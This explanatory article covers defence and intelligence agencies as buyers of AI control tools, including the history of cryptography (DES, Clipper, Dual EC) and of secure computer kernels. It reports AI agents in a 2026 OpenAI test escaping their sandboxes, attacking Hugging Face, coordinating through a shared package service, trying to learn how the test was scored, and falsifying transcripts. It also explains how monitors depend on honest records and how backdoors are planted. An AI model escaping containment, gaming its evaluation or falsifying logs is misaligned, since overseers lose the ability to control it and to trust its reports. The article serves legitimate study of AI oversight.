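# Military and intelligence agencies as early buyers of AI safety technology

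## What are AI control tools, and who are the military and intelligence buyers?

AI control tools are techniques and products for testing, monitoring, understanding, containing or restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so that people can rely on it or stop it. AI developers build many of these tools for their own use. Governments also use them, including armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence agencies, which fund the tools, buy them and write purchase requirements. Defence buyers have a long record with security technology. They funded, set standards for and restricted much of modern cryptography and much of the work on proving software correct, and their early purchases helped move the integrated circuit from the laboratory into production.

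The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions and write software. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using other programs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's output scores well, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. Nobody can yet reliably predict from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation.

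That gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. Any organisation that means to run such agents on its own networks, including a military, has the same reasons to want both.

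### What the tools do

DualChem tests both what AI models can do (capability) and what they tend to do (behaviour). Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, developed it with the US government's centre for AI testing. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 per cent of the time. They tended to answer even questions they had recognised as open to misuse, and they did not answer less often as the risk rose. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill.

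Monitoring tools watch a system while it runs. Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they act, and a second model can read that text and alert a person if it mentions, for example, stolen passwords. OpenAI ran such monitors over its records after the break-in and found that attempts to find hidden files and probe network settings had grown more frequent during a training run behind the model chiefly responsible. At the time, though, the alarm came from a security alert about odd use of credentials on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A monitor also depends on the accuracy of the record it reads, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

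Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings directly. One simple tool is a probe. To build one, researchers feed a model many true and many false statements, record the internal numbers that each statement produces, and look for weights that make the weighted sum of those numbers high for the true statements and low for the false ones. They can then apply the same weights to the numbers from a new statement. It is hard to know what the probe detects, since it may be picking up the style or subject of the statements instead of their truth.

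Other tools look for faults that somebody planted on purpose. A person who can tamper with training data can teach a model to behave normally except when a chosen trigger appears. For example, a program for reading road signs might get every sign right except a stop sign with a small yellow sticker, which it reports as a speed limit. Ordinary tests miss this kind of fault, called a backdoor, because they are unlikely to include the sticker. Detection tools search for small changes to the input that flip the model's answer suspiciously easily, or for traces of the trigger in the model's internal numbers. An army that uses models or data from outside suppliers has an obvious reason to want these tools.

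Containment limits what a system can reach. OpenAI ran its agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers, and cut many of them off from the internet. It left them one internal service for installing software packages, which was itself connected to the internet. The agents made this service send requests for them and left messages for one another in its folders.

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, that a design or program satisfies a written specification. Nobody knows how to write a full specification of good conduct for a language model, so the proofs concern the ordinary software around it. An engineer might prove, for example, that the gateway between a sandbox and the network never forwards a request to an address off an approved list. This is a stronger guarantee than testing provides, because the proof covers all inputs and a test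 tries only some. But the proof covers only what the specification states, so a gateway that met its specification would not have helped at OpenAI if the package service had been on the approved list.

### Four roles of a defence buyer

A defence agency can fund research on a technology, buy it, set standards for it or restrict it, and often does several of these at once.

A research funder pays for work before there is a product to buy, and can use the money to reshape an industry as well as to obtain a device. *Interfaces Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (Kuan and West, 2021) traces how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promoted modular chip-making in the late 1970s through an interface that let one firm design a chip and another manufacture it. A customer buys the finished product and states in its contracts what the product must do. A standard setter writes criteria that can bind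 people who never sell to the military. The US National Security Agency was involved in developing the Data Encryption Standard, a civilian cipher of the 1970s, and the Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1983 and 1985 defined security grades for computer systems, from D up to A1.

The restrictor's main tool is classification, which legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. The United States has three levels, which a 2009 executive order defines by the harm a leak could reasonably cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The government grants a clearance up to a given level after a background investigation, but the holder may see only the material needed for a particular task. Intelligence agencies divide some material further into compartments, each with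 its own list of approved readers. Britain's levels are Official (which covers most routine government work), Secret, and Top Secret.

Export controls reach further, since they can stop a company from sending unclassified goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Contracts can add other limits. In *Anteing Up*, Slomovic (1988) found that the Pentagon's programme for very high-speed chips, which began around 1980, involved classification, two separate sets of export rules, and contract clauses against publishing technical data. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited the prospect of such restrictions as a reason to stay out. Decades earlier, Bell Laboratories had feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor, which it had developed with its own money. The armed forces did not classify it, but Bell had told them about it only a week before the public announcement in 1948.

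### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks foreign communications and protects American ones, so a flaw in a widely used product can be an opportunity for one half of the agency and a danger to the other. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key part in the US government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, and that its deputy director wants access to "all" of them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to do research of military interest. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies and has funded work on detecting planted faults. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which dates from 2022, helps the armed services adopt and test AI.

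Britain's GCHQ has the same two duties as the NSA. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is a civilian body, and so is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By late October 2026, CAISI's name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

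Neither centre is a defence buyer, but little separates civilian from military testing. CAISI agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Because it is so small, CAISI has good reason to rely on agencies with more money and more cleared staff.

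### Why an early buyer can steer a technology

An early adopter, a customer who pays for a technology before an ordinary commercial market exists, has influence that later customers lack. Its spending determines which firms survive the expensive first years, and those firms design their products to meet its requirements. If it also controls who may see the results, it decides who can build on them.

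The standard example is the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. IBM, the largest private customer of the big semiconductor firms in 1960, chose not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. Slomovic gives American shipments by year and counts purchases by the Defense Department, NASA, the Central Intelligence Agency, and the atomic energy and aviation agencies as federal. The federal figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates.

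| Year | Federal share (%) | To the federal government ($ million) | All shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94 | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85 | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72 | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53 | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43 | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37 | 115 | 312 |

Federal purchases kept rising throughout, but their share of the total fell because other buyers' purchases rose faster. The exact path of that share is uncertain. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, also gives a series with the same total for 1965 but a government share of only 55 per cent, falling to 36 per cent in 1969 and 10 per cent in 1978. Both series start at 100 per cent and show commercial buyers in the majority before the end of the 1960s.

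Government orders helped create that commercial market by making the product cheap. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 per cent. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost to between 3 and 11 per cent of its original level. Military customers could start the process because they would pay for reliability and small size when others would not. In the middle and late 1950s, they paid about twice the private price for semiconductor devices. They also wanted parts that worked across a wider range of temperatures than germanium allowed, which became a major source of demand for silicon.

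Military research funding did less than military purchases. Each of the armed services had its own miniaturisation programme in the 1950s, and the integrated circuit did not fit any of them. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government funding, though he was well aware of what the military wanted. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize, which attracted private investment without the government having to choose the right design in advance. It is harder to say what would have happened without the military contracts. Computer makers also stood to gain from smaller and more reliable circuits, so the technology would probably have been developed anyway, but the purchases probably shaped it and brought it forward by some years.

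Purchase terms also affected openness. The military insisted on a "second source", another American manufacturer able to make an identical part, in case the original supplier failed. To comply, firms had to exchange designs and share knowledge of their production processes, which spread know-how through the industry. The Pentagon planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years on the later very high-speed chip programme, and spent nearly $900 million in ten. Slomovic reported in 1988 that the programme had met its first performance goals but was struggling to get the chips into weapons. Mowery later concluded that the programme failed to meet its objectives because commercial products by then dominated the market and the government had little influence left.

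It is not obvious where defence buyers of AI control tools stand between those two positions. Model developers already make tests, monitors and sandboxes for their own purposes, which suggests the crowded chip market of 1980. Detectors of planted faults may have few civilian customers so far, so a military buyer could matter as much there as the Air Force did in 1962. The buyers' position affects which tools get built, which failures they guard against, and who may use the tools, read the results and check them. Dual use raises two further questions. Would tools that defence buyers pay for also serve civilians? Could the means of restraining an AI system also make it a more dependable instrument of military force or repression?

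## How did the NSA shape civilian cryptography?

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a number that only the sender and the receiver should know. Someone without the key can try to read the message by looking for a flaw in the cipher or by trying every possible key, which is called a brute-force attack. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on making and breaking ciphers. According to *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977), the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the forerunner of NIST, knew of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA in 1976. Anyone who wanted an expert opinion on a new cipher had little choice but to ask the NSA.

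### The Data Encryption Standard

The National Bureau of Standards wanted one cipher for the unclassified data that federal agencies stored or sent. It asked the public for designs in 1973, got nothing usable, and asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a cipher that grew out of its work protecting messages to Lloyds Bank's cash dispensers. According to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, IBM had already patented a 64-bit cipher for cash machines and a 128-bit one called Lucifer. The NSA had examined both during the patent process and chosen not to classify them.

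The agency's aims are known from its own secret history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, large parts of which the National Security Archive (2008), a research group, got declassified. The NSA historian Thomas Johnson wrote that the agency was divided. A good public cipher could spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages the codebreakers wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the phone calls of American government offices and defence firms, which was a reason to support a strong cipher. The agency accepted the second argument and tried to limit the damage. It hoped that a single influential standard would drive out competitors and leave it with fewer ciphers to worry about. It also wanted the standard to resist every attack except a massive and expensive search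 through the keys.

The NSA could not give IBM orders, but it had expertise to trade. It gave Walter Tuchman, who led the design at IBM, a security clearance and worked on the cipher with him. It then pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56.

Each bit removed from a key halves the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 million billion. Going from 64 bits to 56 cut the number of keys in a brute-force search by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, and going on to 48 would have cut it by the same factor again. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) instead measured the cut from Lucifer's 128 bits, which gives a factor of 2⁷², or nearly 5 thousand billion billion. That figure exaggerates the practical loss, since nobody in the 1970s could have searched even a 64-bit key. The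 practical loss depended on how close the final length came to what a rich attacker could afford to search.

Critics soon accused the NSA of forcing the shorter key on IBM and planting a backdoor. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) cleared the agency of both charges, finding that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and that IBM had made all the important decisions itself. Johnson's account does not contradict these facts, but it suggests a different interpretation of them. The committee did not mention that the NSA had asked for a 48-bit key or that it had wanted to leave room for an expensive attack.

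The experts whom NBS called together in September 1976 would have rejected a 48-bit key. They thought 56 bits adequate for business and 64 better, but heard that a longer key had drawbacks. Motorola, for example, expected a 10 per cent increase in the chip's complexity to delay production by about two years. The experts disagreed widely about the cost of an attack. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University and the best-known critic of the design, estimated that a key-searching machine would cost about $20 million. Tuchman estimated ten times that and doubted that anyone would build one.

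In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine to crack 56-bit DES keys for about $130,000. It took 4.5 days on average to find a key, according to NIST's retrospective *Data Encryption Standard*. At the same speed, it would have found a 48-bit key in about 25 minutes and a 64-bit key in a little over three years.

### The secret inside the substitution tables

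The NSA helped strengthen the rest of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES splits each 64-bit block of a message into two halves and mixes them in sixteen rounds. Each round combines one half with part of the key using "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result goes through eight substitution tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, an attacker could write the cipher as a set of linear equations and solve for the key.

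Outsiders noticed that the entries in the S-boxes, the substitution tables in DES, were not random and suspected a trapdoor. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, gave the real explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He disclosed that the team had known by 1974 of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had built the S-boxes to resist it.

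The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way. The key *k* is unknown, but it cancels out of the difference:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the inputs. If the S-box often turns that input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can guess how the difference will travel through the following rounds. Pairs of messages whose encryptions differ as predicted then reveal bits of the key.

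IBM defended against this by making every such prediction unreliable. For any given input difference, there are 32 pairs of inputs to an S-box, and IBM allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. Each S-box that the difference reaches therefore divides the chance of a correct prediction by at least four. Other rules made the difference spread to at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. The best attack has to predict twelve of the sixteen rounds, or about nineteen S-boxes, so its chance of success is no better than one in 4¹⁹, roughly one in 275 billion.

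Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently developed differential cryptanalysis from 1988 and published it. They estimated that using it to break DES would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, more than a million gigabytes of text. The attacker would have to get the machine that held the key to encrypt all of it. Trying every key takes more computation, but attackers can do that on their own computers.

For about twenty years, IBM kept quiet about its cipher's design principles and the attacks it had tried. At the 1976 workshop, Tuchman explained that IBM had applied for permission to export the cipher and learned that it had used classified design principles without realising it. The NSA then asked the company not to reveal the principles or the details of any attacks it had tried. Coppersmith said that publishing the design principles would have revealed an attack that worked against many other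 ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Secrecy about the design principles of DES reduced trust in it. John Scantlin, whose company wanted to use DES for large money transfers, told the workshop that his people knew how the cipher worked but not why, and that they grew more uneasy the more they analysed it. Hellman insisted that the principles be published, though he conceded that DES was probably the best standard available at the time.

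The participants have never agreed on who deserves credit for the S-boxes, though all their accounts describe a stronger cipher. Coppersmith described the criteria as IBM's. Tuchman told the workshop that the published cipher was exactly what IBM had submitted. But Dickie George, an NSA official, said in 2011 that the agency "had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret*. The NSA may have made the changes while Tuchman was working with it, before IBM submitted the design, in which case all three could be right.

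DES soon stopped serving the NSA's aims. By 1986 the agency had certified more than 400 products that used it, but it then announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote incompatible classified hardware. Banks faced the cost of replacing their equipment, and the alarm helped bring about the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for civilian standards. A single standard also failed to narrow the field as the agency had hoped. DES gave academics a serious cipher to attack, and George conceded that the NSA had greatly underestimated the community that grew up around it.

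### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to withdraw the DES model and sell a Clipper version instead. As an inducement, it promised to buy a large number at over $1,000 each, according to Matt Blaze, who worked in AT&T's research laboratories at the time (*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011). The government also treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, but it offered to let companies export Clipper products freely.

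The Clipper chip used a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack, whose 80-bit key has nearly 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key. The chip protected calls well from everyone except the government, which kept copies of the keys under a system called key escrow. The factory gave each chip its own permanent "unit key" and split that key into two parts, each useless without the other. The Commerce Department was to hold one part and the Treasury the other.

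For each call, the telephones agreed on a new session key. Each chip then sent a 128-bit packet, the "law enforcement access field", which held three things:

- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with the unit key
- the chip's 32-bit serial number
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the session key and other data so that the receiving chip could detect an incorrect packet

The chip encrypted the whole packet with a "family key" shared by all Clipper chips. An investigator who had recorded a call would decrypt the packet with the family key and read the serial number. With a court order, the investigator could then get both parts of the unit key, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

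Keeping Skipjack secret helped enforce key escrow. NIST explained in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that if the cipher became public, manufacturers could build devices that used it without escrow. A few outside experts with clearances had examined Skipjack and found no shortcut for breaking it, but they had limited time and resources, and everyone else had to trust their findings.

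Blaze found a way around the escrow without knowing the cipher. The NSA had given him a card that contained a close relative of the Clipper chip, and he experimented with the packets it would accept. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a valid packet, but it lacked the other chip's unit key, so it could check only the packet's checksum and not whether the packet contained the real session key. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random packet would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. A modified telephone could generate random packets until its own chip accepted one, then use that packet in a normal call to any Clipper telephone, and an investigator who opened the packet would find nonsense.

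NIST (1994) replied that the design still met its basic objective and that no other technology offered both strong security and lawful wiretaps. The reply has some force, because a criminal skilled enough to exploit the flaw could more easily have bought a telephone without escrow. But that option was also the weakness of the whole scheme, which could catch only people who chose to use it. Blaze himself thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum.

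NIST received comments on the Clipper standard from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed, but adopted it anyway. Critics objected to the secret cipher and doubted that the government could keep a growing store of keys safe. Walker (1994) testified against the scheme before Congress, pointing to the encryption products that foreign companies could sell without such restrictions. Cost also counted against Clipper, which required a special chip when software was making encryption almost free.

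AT&T was the only company to produce a full Clipper product. The National Research Council reported that by early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its secure telephones in four models, two of which had no Clipper chip. Most buyers of the Clipper-only model were government customers. NIST had estimated that escrow would cost $16 million a year to run. Even if all 15,000 telephones had contained the chip, escrow would have cost more than $1,000 per telephone each year, about as much as the telephone itself.

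The government could make its own departments buy the technology. In 1995 the Pentagon specified 750,000 Skipjack encryption cards for its new messaging system. Unlike the early orders for integrated circuits, these orders did not help create a civilian market, because only the government valued escrow. By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on escrow and relaxed the export rules.

### The Dual EC random number generator

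A cipher is secure only if its keys are hard to guess, and computers get keys from random number generators. A typical generator keeps a secret number, called its internal state, and uses it to compute both its output and its next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict everything the generator will produce, including keys, and can then read encrypted messages without breaking the cipher.

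In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, one of which, Dual EC, came from the NSA. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives the point *sP*. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *P* and *sP* to *s* on a curve of the size that the standard uses. The standard fixed two points on the curve, *P* and *Q*. If *s*ᵢ is the current state and x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, the generator works like this:

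output: rᵢ = x(sᵢQ), without its first 16 bits

next state: sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

On this curve there is always some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. An outsider cannot feasibly find *d*, but whoever chose the points could have picked it first and computed *Q* to match.

Someone who knows *d* can recover the state from a single block of output. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them correspond to points on the curve, and one of those is the true point sᵢQ. Multiplying it by *d* gives

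d(sᵢQ) = sᵢ(dQ) = sᵢP

and the horizontal coordinate of sᵢP is the next state. A little more output shows which candidate is correct, and from then on the attacker can compute everything the generator produces.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, though they could not show that anyone knew *d*. The simplest repair was to generate different points, and the standard described how. Federal purchasing rules discouraged this, because federal buyers require cryptographic products to be certified, and a product had to use the published points to obtain certification.

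In September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The reports described a programme costing about $250 million a year to influence commercial encryption products and standards and make them easier to exploit. The Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had written a weakness into the 2006 standard. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days and removed it from the standard in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a widely used software toolkit. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

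The NSA has never acknowledged knowing *d*. Michael Wertheimer, its director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as outsiders found the possible trapdoor, and called its failure to do so regrettable. The evidence for a deliberate trapdoor is circumstantial but strong, because the agency supplied the points, promoted a slow generator when better ones were available, and ran a programme to insert such trapdoors.

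The case of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, shows how others can exploit such a design. Juniper's firewalls used Dual EC with a different *Q*, and the company said they also passed the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from an attacker. Because of a programming error, the second generator never ran. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced *Q* with their own. If they knew the matching *d*, as they presumably did, they could decrypt traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. Juniper discovered the change only in December 2015.

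Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had included Dual EC because the Pentagon required it for some contracts, and that the intruders were linked to the Chinese government. Both claims rest largely on unnamed sources. If they are true, an American purchase requirement created a weakness in equipment that American agencies themselves used, and a foreign intelligence service could exploit it by changing only one number.

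### CNSA 2.0

The NSA's current effort addresses the threat from quantum computers. A large one could break the public-key methods that most encrypted connections use to agree on a key. GCHQ invented these methods in secret before academics discovered them. An adversary can record traffic now and decrypt it once a large quantum computer exists, so information that must stay secret for decades already needs protection.

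In September 2022 the NSA published the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), a list of algorithms for "national security systems", the networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. The list requires ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for most digital signatures. The security of both depends on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, that nobody knows how to solve efficiently even with a quantum computer. International teams designed both algorithms for a public NIST competition, and rivals spent years trying to break them before NIST issued the standards in August 2024. The list keeps the Advanced Encryption Standard, with 256-bit keys, for encrypting the data itself. That cipher came out of an earlier open contest.

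The NSA uses purchase deadlines to promote new cryptographic algorithms. Its December 2024 guidance requires new equipment for national security systems to comply with its algorithm requirements from 1 January 2027. By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms, and by the end of 2031 they must use the algorithms. Each date allows for exceptions, and the government aims to finish the whole transition by 2035.

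The dates in CNSA 2.0 bind only one group of customers, but a company that sells routers to both the Pentagon and banks has little reason to maintain two versions, so ordinary customers can expect to get the new algorithms sooner than they would have asked for them. In this respect, CNSA 2.0 resembles the early orders for integrated circuits much more than Clipper did, because civilians need the same protection as the military.

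Cryptographers and government agencies still disagree about "hybrid" connections, which combine a new algorithm with an older one so an attacker must break both. Many cryptographers favour them, and the German and French cybersecurity agencies recommend them. The NSA has said that it trusts the new algorithms and will not require hybrids, which add complexity. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer and longtime critic of the agency, argues that the older layer is a safeguard that adds little overhead, and that the NSA's record is a reason to keep it. No one has shown a trapdoor in ML-KEM, one of the new algorithms, and the agency would be taking an extraordinary risk if it protected top-secret American traffic with an algorithm that it knew others might break.

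### Why the agency strengthened some products and weakened others

When the NSA's two missions conflict, its choice seems to depend partly on who else could exploit the weakness. Any foreign mathematician who discovered a flaw in the S-boxes could have used it, and the agency had just learned how much the Soviet Union was collecting, so it had good reason to close the flaw. Anyone with enough money could also exploit the short key, but the NSA could hope to afford this sooner than its rivals.

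Clipper and Dual EC seemed to offer a way out of the conflict, because only the holder of a secret number could exploit the weakness in each. An agency that believes it alone holds the number can recommend the product to its own citizens and still read the messages of others. This makes such a weakness more tempting than an ordinary flaw, and it makes the agency's own use of a product poor evidence that the product is sound. The government could safely approve Clipper devices for information up to the Secret level because it held the keys.

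Outsiders need to be able to check the choices that affect a design's security, and publishing the design does not guarantee that they can. The reasons behind the strong DES S-boxes stayed secret for two decades, but outsiders could still test the S-boxes for weaknesses, and after years of trying they found none that made an attack practical. The equations of Dual EC were public from the start, yet testing could not show whether someone had kept the secret number *d*. Designers can remove that doubt by deriving their constants from a published procedure that leaves no room for choice, and NIST could have required this of Dual EC.

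It also matters whether customers know what they are buying. The buyers who turned down Clipper knew about the escrow because the government had announced it. Buyers of products with Dual EC had only a technical warning, which few of them would have read, and a government certificate that suggested the products were secure.

An agency that tests AI control tools would face a similar conflict. If it found a way to get an AI agent past a widely used monitor, it could tell the developer or keep the method for use against foreign systems that run the same monitor. The developer could not easily tell which it had done.

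## Why did the military market for provably secure computers fail?

From the late 1960s, the American armed forces tried to use mathematical proof to secure computers that many people shared. Encryption protects messages travelling between computers, but it does little for data inside a shared computer, which usually has to decrypt the data to work on it. The armed forces paid for the theory, published a standard and graded commercial products against it free of charge. Hardly anyone, even in the armed forces, bought the products with the highest grade.

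### One computer, several clearances

A computer centre that ran one job at a time could lock its machine in a vault and require security clearances for everyone who touched it. Time-sharing systems, which spread in the 1960s, let many people work at once from terminals in different buildings, with their programs and data in the same memory. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to handle both on one mainframe that people without clearances could also use. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

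The military's controls on secrets were designed for paper. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer with a doctorate in computer science, warned in a 1979 article that anyone who knew how could get the same secrets out of a computer (Schell, 2013, reprinted in an Air Force journal). In 1972 he had commissioned a study of the problem from a panel under the consultant James Anderson. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes the panel's findings, including that friendly attackers, called tiger teams, had got past the controls of every system they tried. The panel put the cost of doing without secure shared machines at $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme.

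Repairing flaws one by one did not make systems secure. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that attackers found repaired systems easier to break into the next time, because the patches introduced new flaws. Nor did a system prove secure when a tiger team, a group assigned to attack it, failed to break in, since the team might only have lacked imagination.

Schell wanted a design that an evaluator could judge without thinking of every attack. His solution was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. It had to be safe from tampering by other programs, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely. Its software part is the security kernel, a very small operating system that runs underneath the ordinary one. An early demonstration kernel had about 20 subroutines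 and 1,000 instructions. If the kernel worked, an enemy could write all the other software on the machine and still be unable to steal anything. Containing AI agents has the same attraction, since it does not depend on understanding the agent.

### The two rules and the printer

Before anyone could prove a kernel secure, they needed a definition of security. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the standard one in the early 1970s at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. Their model has subjects, which are users and the programs running for them, and objects, such as files. Each has a level, from Unclassified up to Top Secret. If L( ) means the level of a subject or object, the two main rules are:

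- **No read up.** A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **No write down.** A subject may read *o*₁ while it can write to *o*₂ only if L(o₂) ≥ L(o₁).

The first rule copies the one for paper documents. The second deals with a danger that paper does not pose. The Air Force could trust an officer with a Top Secret clearance not to copy secrets into an unclassified file, but a program the officer used might do so without the officer's knowledge. For example, a text editor from a hostile supplier could be a Trojan horse, a program that works perfectly as an editor while it copies every Top Secret document into a file that a spy can read. The second rule makes the kernel block the copy, whatever the editor's code contains.

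Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a state that is secure by their definition, and every operation preserves their rules, it can never reach an insecure state. An evaluator therefore has to check each kind of operation only once, not every sequence in which users might combine them. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory objected that a plainly insecure system could pass this test. His hypothetical "System Z" responds to any request by reducing every user and every file to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything without breaking either rule. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but it showed how much a system's security depends on who may change those levels.

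Printing causes a more ordinary problem. A print spooler is a program that puts users' documents in queues for printers. In an office with one printer for Top Secret documents and another for unclassified ones, the spooler handles several jobs at once, so it may have a Top Secret report open for reading when it needs to write the canteen menu to the Unclassified queue. The queue's level is lower than the report's, and the kernel cannot determine which document the spooler is about to write, so it has to block the write. Running the spooler at the Unclassified level would not help, because it could not then read the report.

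The office can install a separate printing system for each level, or it can exempt the spooler from the second rule and trust it not to mix the documents. Designers chose exemptions, and found that they also needed them for backup programs and network connections. But an exempt program could leak anything, so somebody had to prove that every exempt program was safe as well as the kernel. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer, had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and about 10,000 more in the trusted programs outside it.

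The rules also interfered with ordinary work. An officer who had opened a Secret message could not simply send an unclassified reply. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, the Naval Research Laboratory tested a military message system built on the model and found it almost unusable. An earlier system, ADEPT-50, gave each new file the highest classification level of anything its author had opened in that session. Schaefer, who worked with its users at the Pentagon during the Vietnam War, remembered that they would close a file and then be unable to reopen it.

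Even a perfect kernel could not stop programs from signalling to each other through covert channels, which are system features that nobody designed for communication. Suppose that a Top Secret program and an Unclassified program can both read the same unclassified file, and that the system blocks changes to a file while another program is reading it. The Top Secret program opens the file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0. The Unclassified program keeps trying to write to the file and records when the system refuses. Neither program breaks a rule, but at one bit per second this would leak a 56-bit DES key in less than a minute.

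Programs can signal to each other through almost anything they share, including the processor's time. Designers could slow this signaling down, but eliminating it entirely would have made the machines too slow for legitimate users. OpenAI's agents did something similar in 2026, when they left one another messages in a shared service for installing software.

### The contest between NBS and the NSA

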